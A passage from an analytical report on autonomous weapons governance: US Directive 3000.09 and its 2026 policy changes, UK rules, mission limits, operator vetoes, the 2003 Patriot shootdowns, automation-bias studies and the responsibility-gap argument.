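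Enemy deception is harder to handle because an enemy does not choose conditions at random. A weapon might misread one vehicle in 10,000 on an ordinary road, but that average no longer describes the risk if an enemy discovers a paint pattern that always fools the weapon. Every weapon with the same software may have the same weakness, so one discovery could cause failures across a fleet. Adversarial testers can find some of these weaknesses in advance, but finding none is only limited reassurance, since the enemy may have more time, captured weapons to study, or an idea the testers missed.

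A software update also weakens the earlier evidence, because the earlier trials measured a different program. Engineers usually repeat the same set of tests after each update, which catches many accidental changes. But if they repeatedly tune the software to pass those tests, the tests gradually stop measuring how it performs in new situations. Repeating all 30,000 trials for every update would be impractical, so someone has to judge how much of the old evidence still applies. The US directive assigns this judgement to particular offices.

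### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current directive took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The version it replaced, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), contained the same words.

The standard is looser than many descriptions suggest. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, notes that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The 2023 text does not change this. A commander might exercise the necessary judgement by choosing the area, time and target profile, without seeing any of the targets. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version explains what level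 of judgement is appropriate. The department can reply that the right level differs between a missile defence system and an armed drone, but the wording alone gives designers little guidance.

A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or request further input from the operator. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training.

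The Department of Defense requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to go through verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the intended use. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when the parts work together. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI on new data. These requirements apply however the department buys the weapon, including through a fast-track purchase.

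After the initial operational tests, the directive requires engineers to check that software updates have not weakened critical safety features and to identify any new "operating states", meaning new combinations of conditions inside the system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing, can require more tests of each new state or of the whole weapon. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for further testing. These rules are a sound way to handle changing conditions, provided that the service notices the changes and the test office has enough people to assess them.

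### Senior reviews, exemptions and waivers

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering the product. These reviews are separate from the legal review, but the approving officials must confirm that lawyers have completed one. The table gives the main differences between the two rounds.

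| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design includes the necessary capabilities | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training work |
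| Testing | Suitable plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Later changes | No separate check | Engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and a monitoring system is in place |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first round, like an early legal review, comes while the design is still easy to change. Officials must also check at that stage that the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

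A modified weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are so substantial that the earlier decision no longer covers them. This resembles Buchan's test of material change for legal reviews, and here too someone has to decide which changes are substantial. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks.

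The Department of Defense exempts several groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles or drones;
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
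- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

These exemptions mostly cover uses with which armed forces have long experience. The directive counts a *particular* formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a type of tank. The ATACMS design that CNAS described would therefore probably count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review, because its submunitions would choose among a group of vehicles that an operator had picked. A drone that searched a region for any tank of a particular model would need that review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons at all.

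An exemption depends on the intended use. If a commander wanted to use an exempt ship-defence gun against people on shore, the weapon would first need specific approval. Under the directive, officials should document why they consider a weapon exempt, which would help an investigator later, but they do not have to publish the decision.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The waiver covers the approval procedure but not the separate section on testing, and other directives still require a legal review, so the power is narrower than critics sometimes imply. But it removes the senior reviewers, who in an emergency are the people most likely to notice that testing was inadequate.

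There is little public evidence of how strict the reviews are, because the procedure produced no known cases in its first seven years. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or the department had waived the review. A waiver fits the spokesperson's statement less well, because a weapon that received one would have needed a review.

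### US policy in 2025 and 2026

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that on 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. That deadline fell on 3 September, but in December the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. There is disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the department's definitions without replacing them.

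Congress considered putting the policy into law, which would prevent the department from abandoning it on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that would make the existing reviews law and define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specifically. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to stop an attack and switch to manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

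Records of near misses and targeting could do more for oversight than another general statement about human judgement. Testers rarely see enough failures to measure a very low failure rate, and records of near misses in service would help them decide where to look for faults. After a bad strike, investigators could use the targeting records to find out why the weapon attacked. However, the public might not see either set of records.

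Most of the text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Its Republican supporters could accept it without opposing autonomous weapons. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its only categorical ban was on using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would block the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That claim goes too far if it means a person must approve each strike, which the 2023 directive has never required.

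On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on its own bill and the one the House passed in July. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on deputy directors for the test office, an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. No heading in its procurement or research and testing titles matches the Senate framework, but the framework may still appear under another title, where a defence bill can also place such rules. The negotiated text was still a bill when it was released, so it had not turned the directive into law.

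The test office has shrunk since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He wrote in a memorandum that some of its work was redundant. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would nevertheless have made the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. The services do most of the testing themselves, so these cuts need not reduce the number of trials, but they leave an office outside the services less able to check whether the trials were realistic.

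The Pentagon is also reorganizing how it buys and uses autonomous weapons. In July 2026 Hegseth created a manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the department's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). A later memo is meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many of those weapons may already be exempt from senior review if an operator supervises them and they only defend against attack, so ordinary testing is the more important safeguard.

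On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. It is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and to send the president a choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation.

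The command would have "service-like authorities", which could blur a useful division in the directive. The services and defence agencies now design and test weapons and certify their operators, while combatant commanders must use the weapons within approved limits. If the new command takes on work from both sides, the people who want a weapon quickly may gain more influence over the evidence for it. But a single command could also collect performance data from every service and spot a shared fault sooner. The result will depend on who controls the tests, which the announced deadlines do not specify.

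### Britain's broader rules for AI

The UK Ministry of Defence published the directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936. It applies to AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. It requires military organizations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The directive puts into practice five principles from a 2022 policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The 2022 policy also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

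This phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The more useful difference between the two sets of rules is their scope. The British rules cover AI software that recommends targets to human analysts, which Directive 3000.09 excludes because it is not a weapon. The American directive applies to an autonomous weapon that follows simple hand-written rules, but the British publication does not, because such a weapon contains no AI. A state could combine the two approaches by regulating every autonomous weapon and adding checks on any learning software that influences an attack.

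### Writing human control into contracts

A ministry can enforce few of these requirements unless it writes them into the contract with the manufacturer. A 2026 SIPRI study examines how states are changing military procurement to adopt AI faster, and how they could use the same changes to meet their legal and policy commitments. According to SIPRI's summary, procurement is the stage when officials specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance, which means building justified confidence in a system. The UN's disarmament office lists a March briefing on the study for delegates to the CCW talks (UNODA, 2026).

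Contracts need terms that an engineer can test. "Appropriate human judgement" is too vague for an acceptance trial. A buyer could instead require that an operator be able to stop an attack until a stated number of seconds before impact, and that the weapon abandon its mission if it loses the radio link. The contract could also set separate limits for missed targets and wrongful attacks, and specify the terrain and civilian traffic in which the manufacturer must show that the weapon meets them.

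If the manufacturer owns a weapon's training data and the contract gives the government no right to inspect it, military testers may be unable to find out what the data lacks. Testers also need the weapon's records in a form they can read, and notice of every software change before it reaches the troops. The government can obtain these rights more easily before it signs the contract, while companies are still competing for it.

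Faster procurement could help in some ways. Short contracts give officials more chances to correct a bad requirement, and early contact with developers lets testers ask for useful records before the design is fixed. But a shorter schedule does not reduce the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate. A ministry that cannot run those trials in time can accept a weaker safety claim or restrict the weapon to the conditions in which it was tested.

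## Mission limits and human supervision during an attack

Legal reviewers and test engineers can establish where a weapon is likely to work lawfully, but the commander has to decide whether to activate it at a particular place and time. Because the commander does not choose each target, this decision has to cover every strike the weapon might make. Limits on the mission keep the possible strikes few enough for the commander to judge. An operator can then watch the weapon and stop it if something goes wrong, although this is harder than it sounds.

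### The decision to activate

Before activating the weapon, the commander needs to know what will trigger it, what else in the area could match the target profile, and how a strike would affect anyone nearby. According to the ICRC, this includes knowing how the sensors perform in that day's weather and light, and how they respond to jamming and decoys. Activating a weapon against troop carriers without knowing whether other objects could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, even if reviewers have approved the weapon.

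The ICRC treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack, so the commander normally has to weigh the civilian harm expected from each possible strike against the military advantage of that strike alone. But if the strikes belong to a single operation with defined limits, the commander can judge each one in light of the whole operation. For example, an air force might send loitering munitions against several radars as part of an assault on the enemy's air defences.

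Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, discuss a test of control proposed by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Under this test, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. Commanders can meet this test without being certain of the result, but they have to be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they had in mind. That confidence falls quickly where civilians, soldiers and other machines are moving about.

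### What each limit does

Limits on target type help the commander predict whether a target will still be lawful when the weapon strikes. A warship remains a military objective from one hour to the next, but a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one picking it up to fire.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of civilian objects that the weapon encounters. Take the earlier example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly matching each civilian vehicle, and suppose that five such vehicles enter each square kilometre of the search area every hour. The expected number of wrongful matches is

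vehicles per km² per hour × area × hours × error rate

The weapon encounters about 2,000 vehicles when it operates over 100 square kilometres for four hours, and has an 18% chance of making at least one wrongful match. Limiting it to 25 square kilometres and one hour reduces the encounters to 125 and the chance to about 1%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the commander's estimate of the traffic is roughly right.

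A limit on the number of attacks is useful when the estimated error rate is wrong. If the target profile also matches a local make of bus, a weapon with one warhead can destroy one bus before somebody examines the result, whereas a swarm could destroy dozens. The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. It exempts certain weapons from its ban only if they have fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single object.

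The ICRC also wants armed forces to use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. This would bring the number of civilian vehicles in the calculation close to zero, but only while fences, patrols or warnings keep people out.

Tight limits have a military disadvantage, because the commander needs better intelligence about where the enemy is. Even a weapon confined to a small area may not comply with the rules of engagement. One mode of Britain's Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a box drawn by an operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an earlier version, which had only this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

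### When circumstances change after activation

Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. In that time, the enemy could move a mobile radar from an empty field to a street beside a hospital. A commander who could reasonably have foreseen such a move should have taken it into account in the original judgement, perhaps by allowing a much shorter search.

If the commander learns of the move later, the law requires the commander to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. This duty is of little use if nobody can contact the weapon. The ICRC does not accept that a weapon's speed or design excuses its user from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a slower weapon would have allowed someone to intervene and spare civilians, the attacker may have been obliged to use it. When activating a weapon that nobody can recall,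 the commander must therefore also justify choosing it.

### Approving a strike and vetoing one

If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval for each strike holds fire, while a weapon subject only to a veto goes ahead with the attack. This difference matters most when the operator is distracted, unsure or out of contact. Only the second kind of weapon is autonomous in the sense used here.

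Approval can still become a formality, as Roff and Moyes warned in the case of a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them. A veto is more likely to fail than approval because several things have to work at once.

The operator needs some information that is independent of the software's conclusion. A symbol labelled "missile" shows that conclusion but gives the operator no way to check it. A video image, a second sensor or a report from another unit might provide one. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require the system to explain its choice of target in terms people can understand.

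Operators often have less time to stop an attack than it first appears. For example, a drone might show its operator the target 15 seconds before impact and be able to abandon its dive until 3 seconds before impact. If the radio link takes a second in each direction, the operator has 10 seconds to look, decide and press the button. If three drones dive at once, the operator has a little over three seconds for each. A contract that provides for a stop button should therefore also specify how many weapons one person may supervise.

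Operators also need training in how the weapon fails, including practice with false alarms. They need the authority to stop an attack without first asking headquarters, and some assurance that their superiors will not punish them for a cautious decision that turns out to be wrong. Without these, operators may take the blame for a strike they had no real chance of preventing. The later section on the operator's criminal liability covers this problem.

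### When the link is jammed

A veto also depends on a working communications link, which an enemy will try to jam. Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do if it loses contact. The operator can no longer veto the attack if the weapon carries on, but the enemy can defeat the weapon by jamming if it is designed to stop. A compromise is to have the weapon circle briefly while it tries to reconnect, and then return to base or deactivate itself.

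The ICRC holds that any weapon its user cannot monitor and deactivate in time must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself, with a backup that deactivates it. The 1907 treaty on naval mines already required mines to become harmless if their users lost control of them.

Self-deactivation limits how long a weapon can make mistakes, but it does not detect them. A drone that shuts down ten minutes after losing its link can still hit a bus in the fifth minute, and the ICRC does not regard self-deactivation as a sufficient precaution by itself. If the link works for 70% of a mission and the operator would veto 80% of wrongful attacks while it works, the veto would prevent about 56% of all wrongful attacks, or fewer if jamming is heaviest near the targets. A commander who expects the enemy to jam the link should judge the mission as if there were no veto.

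### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience with the system as an army psychologist and air defence specialist. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it is an autonomous weapon that fires unless an operator stops it.

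Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that was designed to work at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When it entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode, but crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley believes that the Army came out of that war with too much faith in the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but could not persuade the officials who developed the system and its training. The Army later reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

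At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

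The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

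The crew were also poorly informed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the codes for one of the identification systems that allied aircraft used, and the Tornado's encrypted identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The board lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. They were free to hold fire, but had little time, poor information and training that encouraged them to shoot.

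After this accident, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could remain in automatic mode without firing. This was supposed to give people time for a second look. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* identified the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was on a bombing run near Karbala.

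The standby order was a reasonable safeguard, but it changed the effect of a routine command, and the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch, which he considers unfair hindsight. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command, which ran the war, later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

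The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units faced nine threatening missiles among some 41,000 allied flights. The panel called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also criticized the military's identification equipment, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

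These figures help explain why supervision was so difficult. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, so Patriot almost always seemed to work, and most crews could go through the war without seeing such an error. But Hawley counts two allied aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, so crews still needed to be suspicious of the system.

### What the Army learned about training

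An Army briefing in 2003 acknowledged that the officers who controlled Patriot engagements had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked researchers how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people monitor automated systems poorly when nothing unusual happens for long periods, and that when something does happen, they need time to work out what is going on. They also lose skills they no longer practise. Automation can therefore increase the need for training, since the operator has to understand the system well enough to recognize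 its rare mistakes.

In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". He recommends training with difficult cases instead of rote drills, so that crews learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. After 2003, the Army began teaching trainees to question Patriot's classifications and added incidents like the shootdowns to their exercises. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that soldiers moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

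### Experiments on automation bias

Accident investigations cannot show how often people accept bad advice from a machine, because they leave out the cases that end well. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden.

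In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The rates for AI advice include people who corrected a mistake after good advice, so they measure reliance on AI rather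 than errors caused by it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with participants in the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The error rates below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

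| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate of following AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

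The cadets were less than half as likely as the public group to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public group. These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that military training caused the difference. The surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers who may differ from the public in ways the adjustment misses.

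The last row of the table probably exaggerates distrust of AI. The number of rounds analyzed is about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were included. If so, people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with also counted as "rejecting" its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Still, wrongly rejecting a system's output, the opposite error to automation bias, can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system.

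Supervising a real weapon is also harder than the task in this experiment. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which encourages an independent check, while a Patriot operator sees the system's classification first. The survey took the cadets about 12 minutes, so it could not test vigilance over a long shift. It also could not test whether people act without a prompt from the system, which is closer to what a veto often requires.

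Research on other kinds of automation suggests that operators may supervise a more reliable weapon less well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from misplaced trust when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and check it independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Showing operators the reasons for a target choice, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, might therefore do harm unless designers test the display with real operators.

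### How long people check targets in recent wars

Most of the evidence from recent wars is about decision aids, not autonomous weapons. It is still relevant because both depend on people noticing when the software is wrong.

Early reports on Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza said that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept under the rules of engagement. If that is right, the crucial human decision came earlier, when commanders decided how uncertain an identification could be. A longer check would not necessarily protect civilians if the analyst was applying a loose standard.

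The US military's Maven system also shows how much software can speed up targeting. Before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

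These figures describe the whole process, not the time anyone spent checking a particular target. An investigator could use staffing records to work out an upper limit on the average time per check. If 20 people each worked 12 hours and checked 1,000 targets between them, they could have spent an average of at most 14.4 minutes on each. Some checks could still have been very short, so records of individual decisions would be much better evidence.

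### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single form of human control suits every weapon. States dispute what "human control" should mean, but they assign people three tasks whatever the weapon: to prevent harm when the machine fails, remain answerable for unlawful attacks, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. The amount of control these tasks require depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale, which runs from the most human control to the least.

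| Level | What people and software do | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Any weapon, by default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Any weapon, by default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Planned attacks on targets that people have already chosen; attacks on people where no civilians are present, such as some deserts or the high seas |
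| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Not acceptable, unless limits on time and area are so tight that people have in effect chosen the target |

Only levels 4 and 5 are autonomous in the sense used here. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as learning, swarming or long loitering, would be reasons to require level 1 or 2. The strict default would apply to every weapon unless states agreed internationally on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer this to the ICRC's proposal, which lists prohibitions and restrictions but has no default for cases it does not mention.

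Their approach avoids two extremes. One is a rule requiring approval for every shot, which could ban useful missile defences. The other is the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which is satisfied if people exercise control while planning an attack. Control at the planning stage may be enough for a fixed target that planners have already located, but not for a weapon that searches for targets as they appear. But the default would be hard to put into practice because states would have to agree on each exception. It also treats approval at level 3 as much stronger than a veto at level 4, which is true only if the person has enough time and information to refuse.

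The main military objection to requiring human approval is that it can be too slow. Hawley accepts this for ballistic missiles because many arriving at once could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. In that situation, trusting the system too little can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused casualties or damage. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required specific approval for every Patriot launch, and getting that approval often takes too long against a ballistic missile.

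The objection is weaker for attacks on the ground, where the attacker usually chooses when to begin. Some targets are exceptions, such as a mobile rocket launcher that comes out of hiding for only a few minutes. But it may be better to lose that target than to strike something nobody has checked. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that keeping attacks at a pace people can follow reduces the risk that opposing autonomous weapons will start or escalate a fight before anyone can intervene.

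Armed forces could use both arrangements in one system, letting operators veto attacks on missiles but requiring their approval for attacks on aircraft. Patriot already had the two modes needed for this. But combining them works only if the software can distinguish missiles from aircraft, and in both of the 2003 shootdowns it had classified an aircraft as a missile.

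## The argument that no human can fairly be blamed

Mission limits and supervision make wrongful strikes less likely but cannot prevent all of them. When an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared, the obvious people to blame are its programmers, commander and operator. Some philosophers argue that none of them can fairly be blamed if the weapon is autonomous enough. In their view, armed forces should not use such a weapon because it leaves a responsibility gap.

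### From learning machines to weapons

The argument began with machines in general. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. With ordinary machines, it is rarely hard to decide who is responsible. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

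It is harder to assign blame when machines keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records which kinds of terrain were difficult to cross and chooses its route accordingly. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to do so, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. Some software learns by trial and error while in use, so its makers have to allow it to make mistakes. Matthias adds that good average performance does not determine who is responsible for a particular mistake. Even so, he thinks that society cannot do without such machines and will have to adapt its morals and laws to them.

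*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) draws a stricter conclusion about war. In its example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The software has not malfunctioned. It recognizes that the soldiers are surrendering and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom to try here.

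Combining the two papers gives the following argument:

1. People deserve blame for a killing only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The programmers, commander and operator of a sufficiently autonomous weapon each lack control or foresight when it chooses its victims.
3. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame, because nobody can punish a machine.
4. There is nobody else to blame.
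5. Therefore, when such a weapon kills wrongfully, nobody deserves the blame.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
7. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons.

Lines 5 and 7 follow from the others, so a critic has to reject one of the remaining five.

Sparrow gives two reasons why the programmers cannot fairly be blamed. First, they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, so whoever deploys it accepts that risk. Second, the more the weapon learns for itself, the less responsible they are for what it does, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after growing up and leaving home. The commander's orders influence such a weapon but do not determine what it does. Requiring an operator to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while,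 but Sparrow expects armed forces to abandon this rule as combat gets faster and enemies attack the communications links. Even an operator who does approve each strike may be relying on a computer's mistaken information about the battlefield.

Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that its behaviour is somewhat unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander remains responsible when it hits the wrong people. His argument applies only to a weapon that acts on its own reasons and can revise them. The weapon must also be unable to suffer, since otherwise it might itself be fairly punished. Patriot and Harpy do not fit this description, because people decided what these weapons should attack. Only Matthias's worry about unpredictability applies to them.

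### Control over a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenges the claim that commanders lack control. Under his test, a commander controls an outcome only if it reliably depends on the commander's order. A commander who sends a weapon with no radio link to patrol a large region does not control any particular strike, because the weapon might just as easily have hit something else or nothing. But the commander controls whether people in that region face the risk of a strike. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer's inability to control which captive dies does not excuse the killing.

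Commanders can often control the size of the risk as well. In the earlier example, searching a smaller area for less time cut the chance of a wrongful match from 18% to about 1%. A commander who orders the larger search without needing it chooses to make a strike on a bus much more likely, even without choosing which bus the weapon hits.

Matthias could reply that this is only a statistical fact and does not make anyone responsible for a particular death. But people often blame others for taking risks. They blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though the driver did not choose which child stepped into the road. Similarly, commanders cannot foresee each mistake, but they can expect some, especially if testers have told them the failure rate.

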